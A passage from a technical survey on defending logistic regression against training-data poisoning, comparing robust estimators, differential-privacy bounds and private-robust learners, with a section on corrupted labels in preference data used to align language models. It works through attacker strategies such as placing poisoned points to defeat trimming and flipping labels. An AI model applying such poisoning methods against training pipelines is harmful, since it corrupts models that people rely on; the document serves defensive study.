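If the attacker can replace any αn of the n labels but no features, the error is of order α log(1/α). The features must be sub-Gaussian, meaning extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The dataset must have at least order p/α² points, where p is the number of features. For 784 features and 1% poisoning, that is about 8 million before constants. The algorithm refits the model in full each round and stops after at most order 1/α² rounds, which before constants is 100 at 10% poisoning and 10,000 at 1%.

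The proof uses both factors of the gradient (σ(z) − y)·x. A poisoned point survives the trimming only if its loss is no larger than that of the clean points dropped in its place, which limits the size of σ(z) − y. The other factor, x, comes from honest contributors, and no small group of sub-Gaussian points has an extreme average.

When the attacker also controls the features, nothing limits the second factor, and the loop can fail completely (own example). Suppose the clean features are standard normal, θ* has length 1, and the attacker adds one poisoned point for every ten clean ones, placing each at −1,000θ* with a positive label. In the first round every point is equally likely, so the selection is arbitrary and keeps most of the poisoned points. The first fit is then about −0.006θ*. This small vector still gives the poisoned points a score of about 6 and a loss near zero, while clean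 points have losses of around 0.69. In the next round the loop keeps all the poisoned points and drops the clean points that agree most with θ*, and it never recovers.

Awasthi and colleagues therefore filter the data before starting the loop. They rescale the features using the covariance of the clean data, then filter until the remaining features have nearly the same covariance as clean ones would. The error is again of order α log(1/α), even though the attacker may now replace whole points.

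However, the defender must know the clean covariance. To get an error nearly proportional to α, the filter has to prevent shifts of order α√(log(1/α)), which add only about α log(1/α) to the variance. At 1% poisoning, that is an increase of 4.6% (own calculation). To detect it, the defender must know the clean variance to within less than that amount, and cannot learn it that precisely from a poisoned dataset alone. In practice, the defender probably needs a separate set of trusted data. If only the labels are corrupted, the defender can use the method without knowing the covariance.

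### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and sampling terms.

| Method | What the attacker controls | Clean features | Order of the error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gradient descent (Prasad and colleagues) | Features and labels of a random share α | Bounded eighth moments | √(α log p) | About log(1/α) steps, each of order p³ |
| Robust Newton (Ioannou and colleagues) | Features and labels of a random share α | Bounded eighth moments | p√(α log p), or √(α log p) if any four features are independent | About log log(1/α) steps, each of order p⁶ |
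| Trimmed gradients (Liu and colleagues) | Features and labels of any αn points | Sub-Gaussian, s relevant features | α√s · log(np) | Nearly proportional to np per step |
| Trimmed likelihood (Awasthi and colleagues) | Labels of any αn points | Sub-Gaussian | α log(1/α) | Up to order 1/α² refits |
| Trimmed likelihood with a filter (Awasthi and colleagues) | Features and labels of any αn points | Sub-Gaussian, known covariance | α log(1/α) | The same, plus a fast filter |

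For 60,000 points with 784 features, of which ten matter in the sparse model, the leading terms are (own calculation):

| Leading term | α = 1% | α = 5% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| α log(1/α) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| √(α log p) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| α√s · log(np) | 0.56 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| p√(α log p) | 202 | 453 | 640 |

These numbers show how fast the protection weakens as α grows, but they are not guaranteed errors and cannot rank the methods at a given α, because each term has its own unknown constant. Ten times as much poison multiplies the bound for robust gradient descent by 3.2, the one for trimmed likelihood by 5 and the one for trimmed gradients by 10. The slow growth of √α is not an advantage in itself, because the bound also improves slowly as the poison gets rarer.

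The theorems also hold only for α below a limit that is stated without constants, so a defender who expects 5% or even 1% poisoning cannot tell whether the guarantee applies.

### The error that no estimator can avoid

Awasthi and colleagues call their rate nearly optimal because it almost matches a lower bound of order α, but the work they cite for this bound concerns regression with a numerical outcome and normal noise. A year later, Ioannou and colleagues knew of no lower bounds for generalised linear models as a whole, the family that includes logistic regression. For linear regression, they report that the best possible error is of order α when the features are normal with equal variances, and of order √α when the features only have bounded fourth moments.

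The usual proof technique carries over to logistic regression (own calculation). If the true vector could be either of two that point the same way but differ in length, an attacker can in either case flip just enough labels to make the data look as if they came from a model halfway between the two. No learner can then tell which vector is the true one, so for at least one of them its error must be at least half the distance between the two.

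With standard normal features and vectors of length around 1, this gives an unavoidable error of about 7α, which is 0.07 at 1% poisoning, 0.36 at 5% and 0.72 at 10%. If the two vectors differ in direction instead of length, the error is about 6α. Neither figure depends on p. No estimator for logistic regression can therefore guarantee an error of smaller order than α, and trimmed likelihood comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

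The leading terms alone are a poor guide to actual errors. At 5% poisoning, α log(1/α) is 0.15, less than half the error floor of 0.36. If the theorem covers 5% poisoning in this model at all, its constant must be greater than 2.

An attacker who can flip enough labels can prevent any estimator from recovering even the direction of θ*. When θ* has length 1, even the true model predicts only 67.5% of the labels correctly, so an attacker can make the labels 50/50 random and independent of the features by flipping 17.5% of them (own calculation).

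### When some sources are dirtier than others

All of these bounds use a single poisoned share for the whole dataset, but a defender may trust some sources more than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give every point its own known probability of corruption. Their estimator discards all points whose probability exceeds a threshold t and treats the rest as if they all had probability t. For linear regression with normal features, its squared error is at most of order

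p/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of points kept, and the defender chooses the t that makes the sum smallest. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this by more than a factor of order √p. Rough knowledge of the probabilities is enough, as long as it is right to within a constant factor.

Suppose one source supplies 10,000 points with 1% corruption and another supplies 90,000 with 10%. With 20 features, the sum is 0.002 for the cleaner source alone and 0.010 for all the data, so the defender should discard the 90,000 points from the more corrupted source. With 784 features, the sum is 0.078 for the cleaner source alone and 0.018 for all the data, so the defender should keep both sources (own calculation).

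The theorems of Chaudhuri and colleagues cover mean estimation and linear regression, not logistic regression. Robust gradient descent turns logistic regression into a series of mean estimates, so a similar threshold may well work for logistic regression, but this extension would need its own proof.

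## What differential privacy proves about poisoning

The theorems for differentially private learners hold for every dataset, and a defender can calculate their bounds numerically, whereas the error bounds for robust estimators need assumptions about the clean data and leave their constants unspecified. For logistic regression, the main requirement is that every feature vector has norm at most 1, which the defender can ensure by rescaling or clipping. But the group privacy guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned points, so even at ε = 0.1, which is fairly strong privacy, 30 poisoned points out of 10,000 make it nearly worthless.

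### How far poisoned points can move a penalised fit

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) gives two ways to make penalised logistic regression private. The simpler one relies on a property of the ordinary, noiseless fit.

If all feature vectors have length at most 1, so do the per-point gradients (σ(z) − y)·x. Suppose an attacker replaces k of the n points. The gradient of the poisoned objective is zero at the poisoned solution, so the gradient of the clean objective there equals the difference between the two gradients. Only the replaced points contribute to this difference, each adding at most 1/n for the old point and 1/n for the new one, so the clean gradient has length at most 2k/n.

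The ridge penalty does the rest. It makes the gradient of the clean objective grow by at least Λ for every unit of distance from the clean solution. A gradient of at most 2k/n therefore means that the poisoned solution is close to the clean one:

‖θ_poisoned − θ_clean‖ ≤ 2k/(nΛ) = 2α/Λ

Chaudhuri and colleagues state the case k = 1, where the limit is 2/(nΛ), and the general case follows directly from their lemma. The limit 2α/Λ also holds if the attacker adds k points instead of replacing them, where n is the total number of points after the attack. An attacker who can only flip labels changes each gradient by x, so the limit halves to α/Λ (own calculations).

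This is already a certificate, and it involves no randomness. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) gives the general principle that, once we know which coefficients an attacker can reach, the worst of them limits how far the attacker can succeed at any goal. Here, no input's score can move by more than 2α/Λ, because inputs also have length at most 1. If a score is further than that from zero, the yes-or-no prediction cannot change. With Λ = 0.01 and 0.1% poisoning, the limit is 0.2, so every prediction with a probability above 55% or below 45% is safe. At 1% poisoning, the limit is 2, and the probability must be above 88% or below 12%.

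*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) calls this property prediction stability. Classical algorithmic stability is weaker because it concerns a change to one training point, chosen without regard to the test input. A poisoner can change many points and choose them to target a particular test input. The limit 2α/Λ covers this attacker because it holds for all possible replacements at once.

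The certificate is useful only if scores can exceed the limit, but the penalty also keeps scores small. At the minimum, the gradients of the penalty and the average loss cancel, so Λ‖θ‖² equals the average of m/(1 + e^m), where m is a point's score with the sign reversed for negative points. This average is never above 0.28, so ‖θ‖ is at most 0.53/√Λ. For Λ = 0.01, this limit is 5.3, which is tighter than the 8.3 implied by Costa and colleagues' bound. The table shows the effect on the certificate (own calculation).

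| Λ | Longest possible coefficient vector | Largest shift at α = 0.1% | At α = 1% | At α = 5% | Share beyond which no prediction can be certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16.7 | 2 | 20 | 100 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 20% |

The last column assumes the most favourable possible dataset, so real datasets will usually lose their certificates earlier. A stronger penalty helps only up to a point, because as Λ grows, scores eventually shrink as fast as the limit does, and the last column never reaches 25%. When Λ is that large, θ becomes proportional to the average of yx (with labels of ±1), the same correlation that RoLR starts from. This average is a problem for RoLR because a clean point there can have length √p, whereas here no point is longer than 1.

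The length limit also makes the regularization stronger for a given Λ. An image with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can have length 28, so the defender has to divide the features by 28. To give the same predictions, the coefficients must then be 28 times larger, which makes the penalty on them 784 times larger. A value of Λ = 0.01 on the rescaled images thus corresponds to 7.84 on the original ones (own calculation).

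### Output perturbation

The fit without noise is not differentially private. Someone who knows all records but one could often work out the last from the exact coefficients. Output perturbation fixes this by training as usual and then adding a random vector b to the coefficients. Its direction is uniformly random, and its density falls exponentially with its length:

density of b ∝ e^(−β‖b‖), with β = nΛε/2

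The average length of b is 2p/(nΛε), so stronger privacy and more features mean more noise.

The privacy proof takes one step from the stability limit. Suppose training set D produced the model θ with noise b. To get the same θ from a training set D′ that differs in one record, the noise has to make up for the shift between the two fits. The required noise vector is therefore longer or shorter than b by at most 2/(nΛ), which changes its density by a factor of at most

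e^(β · 2/(nΛ)) = e^ε

When k records are replaced, the shift is at most 2k/(nΛ) and the factor is e^(kε). This derives the group privacy bound directly, without changing the records one at a time.

### Objective perturbation

The second method adds the noise before the fit. Objective perturbation minimises

(1/n) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (Λ/2)‖θ‖² + (1/n) b·θ

The last term pushes the solution in a random direction, much as an extra training point would. Each possible output θ corresponds to exactly one noise vector b, which cancels the gradients of the data and the penalty at θ. If one record changes, the vector needed for the same θ changes by the difference of two gradients, which has length at most 2. Since the noise density is proportional to e^(−ε′‖b‖/2), it changes by a factor of at most e^(ε′).

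Replacing a record also stretches or compresses the mapping from noise vectors to models. For logistic regression, this can change the density by another factor of at most (1 + 1/(4nΛ))². The method has to set aside part of its privacy budget for it:

ε′ = ε − 2 log(1 + 1/(4nΛ))

With 10,000 points, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that leaves ε′ = 0.095. At nΛ = 10, it leaves only 0.051 (own calculation). If nothing is left, the method increases the ridge penalty until the stretching factor uses half the budget, leaving the other half for the noise.

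Implementers should follow the printed algorithm of Chaudhuri and colleagues, which sets β = ε′/2, rather than their running text, which gives β = ε. Their proof needs ε′/2, and β = ε would produce less than half the required noise (own observation).

Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, point out that earlier analyses of objective perturbation did not properly treat the dependence between the noise and the solution it produces. For general losses, the corrected guarantee weakens as the number of features grows. Logistic regression avoids this problem because its loss depends on the coefficients only through the score θ·x.

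The guarantee of objective perturbation holds only for the exact minimum of the perturbed objective, but in practice most solvers find only an approximate minimum. Redberg and colleagues extend a variant that tolerates approximate solutions. DP-SGD, the most widely used private training method, avoids the problem by adding noise at every gradient step. It also clips each example's gradient, so it does not need bounded features.

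With either perturbation method, if the same noise vector b is used with the clean and the poisoned data, the two private models are still at most 2α/Λ apart (own deduction). The noise therefore leaves the deterministic certificate unchanged, but it adds a guarantee about the probability that the model falls in any given set. This guarantee also covers goals such as the error rate, which can jump when the coefficients move only slightly.

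### Limits on the attacker's average gain

The limit that Ma and colleagues prove on the attacker's expected gain follows from this guarantee about probabilities. Let C(θ) be the attack cost of a model θ, for instance its loss on certain loan applicants with "approve" as the label, and let J(D) be the average of C over the learner's noise when it trains on D. If D̃ differs from D in at most k records, their Theorem 1 says that, for a non-negative cost and pure differential privacy,

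J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve that shows, for each level a, the probability of exceeding a. "The cost exceeds a" describes a set of models, so group privacy applies to it at every level:

J(D) = ∫₀^∞ P(C(M(D)) > a) da ≤ e^(kε) ∫₀^∞ P(C(M(D̃)) > a) da = e^(kε) · J(D̃)

Dividing by e^(kε) gives the theorem. The argument doesn't depend on logistic regression or on how the learner works, so it covers DP-SGD and both perturbation methods.

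An attacker must therefore poison at least (log τ)/ε records to reduce the cost by a factor of τ. At ε = 0.1, this is 7 records to halve the cost, 24 to reduce it tenfold and 70 to reduce it a thousandfold (own calculation). Poisoning cannot reduce a nonzero cost to zero.

Other attackers want to make something large, such as the model's loss on a test set. Ma and colleagues describe them with a negative cost, minus the loss, for which the theorem becomes

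J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D)

Both sides are negative here, so the average loss can grow by at most a factor of e^(kε). No attacker can drive it to infinity with a finite number of points, but the bound soon becomes very large as k grows.

### What a small δ changes

Many private learners, including DP-SGD and objective perturbation with Gaussian noise, have a δ above zero. Each replaced record can then change a probability by an extra δ, and the later steps multiply these extras. Over k records the total allowance is

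δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

as Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, state in their version of group privacy. An event of very low probability could have an enormous cost, so the theorem now needs a cost whose size never exceeds some maximum C̄. With s = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1), the two bounds of Ma and colleagues are

J(D̃) ≥ max{e^(−kε) · (J(D) + s) − s, 0} for costs between 0 and C̄

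J(D̃) ≥ max{e^(kε) · (J(D) − s) + s, −C̄} for costs between −C̄ and 0

The printed proof of the second bound has the wrong sign in some exponents, but the theorem is correct as stated, because it follows from applying the paper's one-record lemma k times (own check). *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives equivalent bounds for the case where many users jointly train a model and k of them are malicious.

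The first bound can reach zero only when δ is above zero. Under pure differential privacy (δ = 0), an attacker can only shrink a probability by some factor, and repeated shrinking never produces zero. When δ is above zero, a single replacement may remove a probability of δ or less entirely. Once the factor e^(−kε) has made the remaining cost small enough, this allowance can remove the rest. For example, if the cost lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5 on clean data, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 the bound reaches zero at 86 poisoned records (own calculation).

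This difference matters little, because with δ = 0 the same 86 records already bring the lower bound down to about 0.0001, which hardly protects anyone. Also, although the definition permits the average cost to reach zero, an attacker cannot achieve this against every learner. Gaussian objective perturbation gives every region of coefficient space nonzero probability, whatever the training data, so an attacker cannot bring the average cost to exactly zero unless nearly all models have zero cost (own deduction).

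### Thirty points in ten thousand

The error rate is a convenient example because it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a private learner with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 has an average error of 5% when it trains on 10,000 clean points. Poisoning k of them can raise this to at most 5% · e^(k/10). For large k this exceeds 100%, so applying Theorem 1 to the accuracy gives a better limit. Accuracy starts at 95% and cannot fall below 95% · e^(−k/10). The table uses the smaller of the two limits on the error (own calculation).

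| Poisoned points k | Poisoned share α | Highest possible average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 13.6% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 36.9% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 95.3% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.4% |

At 24 or more points, the limit is above 50%, the error of random guessing. A δ of 0.00001 would change the limit little, adding 0.06 percentage points at 20 points.

These figures depend only on the product kε, so a learner with ε = 1 reaches the same limits with a tenth as many points. Jagielski and colleagues note that values of ε around 2 are not uncommon in practice. At ε = 2, one poisoned point could raise the error limit from 5% to 36.9%, and two could raise it to 98.3%.

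Differential privacy also gives a bound that doesn't depend on how the attack's harm is measured. Suppose someone sees the trained model and has to guess whether it came from the clean data or from data with k poisoned points, with both equally likely. They will be right with probability at most e^(kε)/(1 + e^(kε)). At ε = 0.1, that is at most 73% for ten poisoned points and 95% for thirty. A bound near 50% means the attack must be almost undetectable in the model, but as the bound approaches 100%, the clean and poisoned models may be completely different.

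The meaning of ε also depends on what counts as one change. The table uses the definition from Chaudhuri and colleagues, in which one change is the replacement of one record. Redberg and colleagues count the addition or removal of one record, so a replacement is two changes and the factor for k replaced points becomes e^(2kε). If the learner's ε = 0.1 were defined this way, ten replaced points would raise the limit to 36.9%.

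A defender who expects added points should fix nΛ and the noise level of output perturbation in advance, since both would otherwise vary with the size of the dataset. An added point can then shift the fit by at most 1/(nΛ), half the limit for a replaced point, and it uses only ε/2 of the privacy budget (own deduction).

The exponential decay can actually occur with a single feature. Output perturbation then adds Laplace noise, and moving the centre of a Laplace distribution multiplies the probability of a far tail by e^(kε) if every poisoned point achieves the maximum shift. With more features the bound becomes loose, because most of the noise is not aligned with the direction of the attacker's shift. At 20 features and kε = 3, the largest possible shift is only about 0.65 standard deviations of the noise in that direction (own calculation). Tighter accounting can use this to improve the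 bound, but Theorem 1 cannot because it depends only on ε.

### Why a fixed share is so hard to protect

Attackers who contribute to a growing dataset usually keep a share of it, not a fixed number of points. With k = αn, the factor in Theorem 1 becomes e^(αnε). To stop it from exceeding 2, the learner needs

ε ≤ log 2/(αn) ≈ 0.69/(αn)

For 10,000 points this is 0.0069 at 1% poisoning and 0.0014 at 5%. For a million points it is 0.00007 at 1% (own calculation). More data normally reduces the noise needed for privacy because each record matters less, but here the number of poisoned records grows in proportion to n and cancels that reduction. The average noise in output perturbation is therefore 2.9pα/Λ for any n. With 20 features, Λ = 0.01 and 1% poisoning, that is about 58, while the coefficient vector has length at most 5.3.

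Objective perturbation has the same problem. At 5% poisoning and Λ = 0.01, the required ε is too small to cover the stretching factor, so the method must also raise its penalty, to about 0.072 (own calculation).

The deterministic certificate depends on α and Λ but not on n. With Λ = 0.01 and 30 poisoned points in 10,000, no score can move by more than 0.6, so predicted labels stay the same wherever the probability is above 65% or below 35%. Theorem 1 at ε = 0.1 guarantees almost nothing against the same attack, but it still applies when the penalty is too weak to limit the shift or when the learner has no penalty.

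### An average, relative to the clean private learner

J is an average, so a defender learns little from it about the one model they deploy. Suppose the private learner, trained on clean data, produces a perfect model 95% of the time and a model that is always wrong 5% of the time. Its average error is 5%. At ε = 0.1, ten poisoned points may raise the chance of the always-wrong model to 13.6%.

For a single deployed model, applying group privacy to the set of unacceptable models is more informative. If training on clean data gives an error above 20% in one run in a thousand, training with 20 poisoned points at ε = 0.1 does so in at most 7.4 runs in a thousand. The probability that the model wrongly rejects a particular applicant also increases by at most a factor of 7.4, even if the whole attack targets that applicant.

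Xie and colleagues observe that the starting value J(D) depends on the private learner but not on the attacker. Stronger privacy reduces the factor e^(kε) but usually raises the clean error, so the smallest ε does not always give the best limit. For example, a learner with ε = 0.1 and 5% clean error has a lower limit than one with ε = 0.05 and 10% clean error for up to 13 poisoned points. At 30 points, its limit is 95.3%, compared with 44.8% for the more private learner (own calculation).

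Defenders also cannot measure J(D) directly, because the data they hold may already be poisoned. The guarantee holds in both directions, so they can bound J(D) from above and below. If ε = 0.1, up to ten training points may be poisoned, and the private learner has an average error of 5% on trusted test cases, then its average error after clean training would have been between 1.8% and 13.6%.

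## Learners that are both private and robust

By group privacy, poisoning k points multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by at most e^(kε), so a tiny probability can stay small. A private learner that almost never fails on clean data is therefore also robust, even to a fixed share of poisoned points. Conversely, a general construction turns robust estimators into private learners, but it is usually far too slow. For linear regression, a 2025 algorithm is both private and robust, and its running time grows slowly enough to be practical. The closest result for logistic regression covers only corrupted labels.

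### When privacy alone is enough

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, start from a clean dataset and a set of models that count as good, for instance all those within 0.5 of the coefficients fitted to the clean data. Let b be the probability that a private learner trained on the clean data returns a model outside this set. Under pure differential privacy, group privacy then gives

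P(failure with k poisoned points) ≤ e^(kε) · b

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the attacker controls 100 of 10,000 points. The factor is about 22,000, so b must be below about 4.5 in ten million to keep the failure probability on the poisoned data below 1%. With 500 poisoned points, b must be below 2 in 10²⁴ (own calculation). To withstand poisoning of a fixed share of the data, the failure probability on clean data has to fall exponentially as the dataset grows.

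When δ is above zero, the bound weakens to e^(kε) · (b + kδ). With 100 poisoned points and ε = 0.1, δ must be below 4.5 in a billion to keep the δ term under 1%. At δ = 0.00001, the bound exceeds 100% even if the learner never fails on clean data (own calculation).

Programmers often make an unreliable randomised algorithm reliable by running it several times and combining the results. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the repeated runs weaken the privacy guarantee. Ten runs at ε = 0.1 together guarantee only ε = 1. To keep the total at 0.1, each run must use ε = 0.01, which requires about ten times the noise.

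A better design can achieve high reliability with far fewer data points. Georgiev and Hopkins compare private methods for estimating an average vector in which only s entries are nonzero. To reach error a with failure probability b, a fast thresholding method needs a number of points n of order s² · log(1/b)/(a²ε), while a slower method needs only (s² + log(1/b))/(a²ε). The share of poisoned points that privacy alone protects against is about log(1/b)/(nε). This is a²/s² for the fast method but can approach a² for the slower one, which is 100 times as much when s = 10 (own calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms).

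Output perturbation for logistic regression is reliable enough in this sense (own deduction). Let failure mean that the private coefficients lie further than r from the noiseless clean fit. In a large dataset, the probability of failure on clean data falls roughly as e^(−nΛεr/2), and an attacker can multiply it by at most e^(αnε). The product shrinks as n grows if r exceeds 2α/Λ, which is also the limit on how far poisoning can move the ridge-penalised fit.

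This argument helps only when the dataset is large. With 20 features, Λ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and 1% poisoning, it bounds the distance between the private model and the clean fit, with 99% probability, by 10 for 10,000 points and by 2.2 for a million. Only the second bound is informative, because the clean fit's coefficient vector has length at most 5.3. Adding the largest possible shift, 2, directly to the noise gives slightly better bounds of 8.4 and 2.1 (own calculation).

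A private learner that rarely fails must also allow some error on clean data. With standard normal features and a true vector of length around 1, no estimator can guarantee an error below about 7α when a fraction α of the data is poisoned. A private learner that fails with probability b on clean data still succeeds more than half the time with up to log(1/(2b))/ε poisoned points, so the same limit applies to it at that level of poisoning. Its permitted error must therefore be at least about 7 · log(1/(2b))/(nε), which is about 0.1 for the b of 4.5 in ten million above (own deduction). Georgiev and Hopkins use the same reasoning to turn known limits on robust estimation into limits on private estimation.

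### Building a private learner from a robust one

The opposite construction appeared independently in two papers, by Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and by Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*. It gives every candidate model θ a score, which is the smallest number of training points one would have to replace to make the robust estimator return a model within a small distance r of θ. It then picks a model at random, with

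probability of θ ∝ e^(−ε · score(θ)/2)

Replacing one record changes every score by at most 1, so each model's weight and the total weight each change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The probability of selecting a model is its weight divided by the total, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as pure differential privacy requires.

The learner is accurate because a robust estimator is hard to move. Models close to the estimator's actual output have a score of zero. If the estimator's error stays below a when up to k points are replaced, then models much further than a from the truth have scores above k and weights below e^(−kε/2). But there are many more distant models than close ones. If all candidates have length at most R, distant models fill up to (R/r + 1)^p times the volume of the close ones. The low weights outweigh this as long as

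k ≥ (2/ε) · (p · log(R/r + 1) + log(1/b))

Asi and colleagues prove that if r is at most a and the estimator tolerates this many replacements with probability at least 1 − b, then the private learner's error is at most 4a with probability at least 1 − 2b.

This requires the robust estimator to tolerate many replaced points when there are many features. With R = 5, r = 0.1, b = 1% and 20 features, it must tolerate 1,665 replaced points at ε = 0.1, or 17% of a dataset of 10,000, but only 1.7% at ε = 1. The 17% is close to the 17.5% of flipped labels that can make the labels pure noise when θ* has length 1. With the same settings but 784 features and 60,000 images, the estimator must tolerate replacement of 10% of the dataset at ε = 1 and more than the whole dataset at ε = 0.1 (own calculation).

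In low dimensions, privacy and robustness are almost equivalent. Asi and colleagues show that, for estimating a single bounded number, the lowest error possible under privacy is within a constant factor of the lowest error possible when a share of order log(n)/(nε) of the data is corrupted. With p numbers to estimate, the match weakens by a factor of about p. At a fixed ε, this corrupted share tends to zero as the dataset grows.

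The theorem of Asi and colleagues applies to any type of model, including logistic regression. Applying it to the trimmed likelihood estimator of Awasthi and colleagues, which already caps the length of the coefficient vector, could give a private learner with a similar error bound (own deduction). If the attacker can also change features, the clean covariance that this estimator needs would have to come from outside the private data. With a small change, the proof of Hopkins and colleagues shows that the private learner is also accurate on poisoned data.

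However, this learner is computationally infeasible on realistic datasets, because scoring a single model means searching over all sets of records and all possible replacements for them. There are about 10²⁴² ways to choose just 100 records out of 10,000 (own calculation). The learner also has to score every candidate model before it can draw one. Asi and colleagues leave open whether a general construction can preserve the speed of the robust estimator.

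Hopkins and colleagues avoid the search in special cases with the sum-of-squares method, which replaces a hard search with a convex optimisation problem built from polynomial inequalities. They can then compute their score in polynomial time, which means time that grows as a fixed power of the input size. This gave the first private polynomial-time estimators with nearly optimal sample sizes for the mean and covariance of high-dimensional normal data. The estimators also tolerate a nearly optimal share of corrupted points.

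The pure version of the construction needs the cap R because a robust estimator may return anything once most of the data is corrupt. A relaxed version, with δ above zero, does not need this cap. In Asi and colleagues' description, the learner first runs a noisy check on how many records would have to change before the robust estimator became unstable. If the number is too small, it returns no model.

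### Linear regression has an efficient method

*Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) extended the sum-of-squares approach to linear regression, where the outcome is a number. The clean features are normally distributed with an unknown covariance, and the noise in the outcome is standard normal. The attacker may replace the features and outcomes of any share α of the points.

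Their algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy. With probability at least 1 − b, its average squared prediction error exceeds the best possible by at most a², where a must be at least α log(1/α). Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of points it needs is

(p² + log²(1/b))/a² + (p + log(1/b))/(aε) + p · log(R√L)/ε

Here R bounds the length of the true coefficient vector, and L bounds the variance of the features in any direction. For 20 features, a = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and b = 1%, the first term is about 42,000 and the second about 2,500. For 784 features, the first is about 61 million and the second about 79,000 (own calculation). Privacy adds relatively little because the first, larger term does not contain ε.

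The p² is hard to remove because a private method that fails with exponentially small probability is automatically robust to a constant share of corruption, and known lower bounds suggest that any efficient method with that much robustness needs on the order of p² points. These bounds cover only algorithms that use the data through estimated averages. An earlier private regression method needs only order p points in its leading term, but it tolerates corruption in the outcomes, not in the features.

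Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) also study linear models in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*. They assume that the true coefficients come from a known normal distribution and privately approximate the best estimate under that assumption. Their polynomial-time method has a larger error bound than their exponential-time one, and they give evidence that some such gap is unavoidable.

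None of these papers proves equivalent guarantees for an efficient logistic regression algorithm. The technique does not carry over directly, probably because the logistic loss, unlike the squared loss, is not a polynomial in the coefficients. Existing robust methods for logistic regression do not provide these guarantees either. Several rely on filters, and Anderson and colleagues note that it is unclear whether filtering algorithms can be made private.

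Another route might be to run robust gradient descent and estimate each mean gradient with a method that is both private and robust (own suggestion). If every step used a fresh batch of data, as Prasad and colleagues assume in their proof, each record would directly affect only one private estimate, so the privacy loss would not add up over the steps. But the method would need a lot of data and its own proof.

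### Logistic regression with randomised and corrupted labels

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, study logistic regression when the features are not corrupted. They apply it to learning from human preferences, a common way to train language models. A person compares two answers to the same prompt, and the label records which one they prefer. If each answer has a quality score that is linear in its features, the standard model of these choices is a logistic regression on the difference between the two feature vectors.

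The label can reveal something personal, so each person randomises it before sending it. Under randomised response, they send the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, about 73% of the labels stay the same. Unlike the guarantee in the earlier sections, this one covers only the label, but it protects the label even from the organisation that trains the model.

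An ordinary fit to the randomised labels would give coefficients that are too small, since the labels follow the features less closely. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by replacing each received label z (0 or 1) with

ỹ = c(ε) · (z − 1/(1 + e^ε)), where c(ε) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

At ε = 1, a received 1 becomes 1.58 and a received 0 becomes −0.58. If the true label is 1, the average is 0.73 · 1.58 − 0.27 · 0.58 = 1, and if it is 0, the average is 0. The learner then minimises the average of

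log(1 + e^(θ·x)) − ỹ · θ·x

over coefficient vectors of length at most B. With the true label in place of ỹ, this is exactly the logistic loss, so the corrected loss equals the ordinary one on average. It is also still convex, because the correction affects only a term that is linear in θ.

An attacker may corrupt a share α of the labels either before or after the randomisation. Suppose all feature vectors have length at most 1 and the features vary in every direction, with a mean square of at least ξ. Zhou and colleagues then prove that, with probability at least 1 − b, the error in the coefficients is at most a constant times

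α/(γξ) + (c(ε)/(γξ)) · √(log(1/b)/n) if the corruption comes first

c(ε) · α/(γξ) + (c(ε)/(γξ)) · √(log(1/b)/n) if the randomisation comes first

Here γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)) is the smallest curvature of the logistic loss for scores between −B and B. The product γξ plays the same role as Λ in the ridge certificate, where flipped labels can move the fit by at most α/Λ. More data shrinks the sampling term but not the corruption term.

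The extra factor c(ε) comes from the correction (own explanation). At ε = 1, flipping a true label from 0 to 1 raises the probability that the learner receives a 1 from 27% to 73%, a difference of 46 percentage points. The correction multiplies this by 2.16, so the flip changes ỹ by 1 on average. An attacker who flips the label after the randomisation always changes the received label, so ỹ changes by 2.16.

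A better loss function could not remove the factor c(ε) when the features are standard normal (own deduction). Randomisation shrinks the difference in label probabilities between any two possible true models by a factor of c(ε), so an attacker who acts after randomisation needs only 1/c(ε) as many flips to make the models indistinguishable. For small α, this raises the unavoidable error from about 7α to about 7 · c(ε) · α. Zhou and colleagues also believe the factor is tight in this setting, based on known results for estimating means.

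The table shows how much corruption the bounds allow for 20 features and B = 1. The unknown constant is set to 1 and ξ to 1/20, the largest value possible when feature vectors have length at most 1. The last two columns give the share of corrupted labels at which the corruption term alone reaches 1, an error that the all-zeros vector never exceeds (own calculation).

| ε | Labels left unchanged | c(ε) | Corruption before randomisation | Corruption after randomisation |
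|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20.0 | 0.98% | 0.05% |
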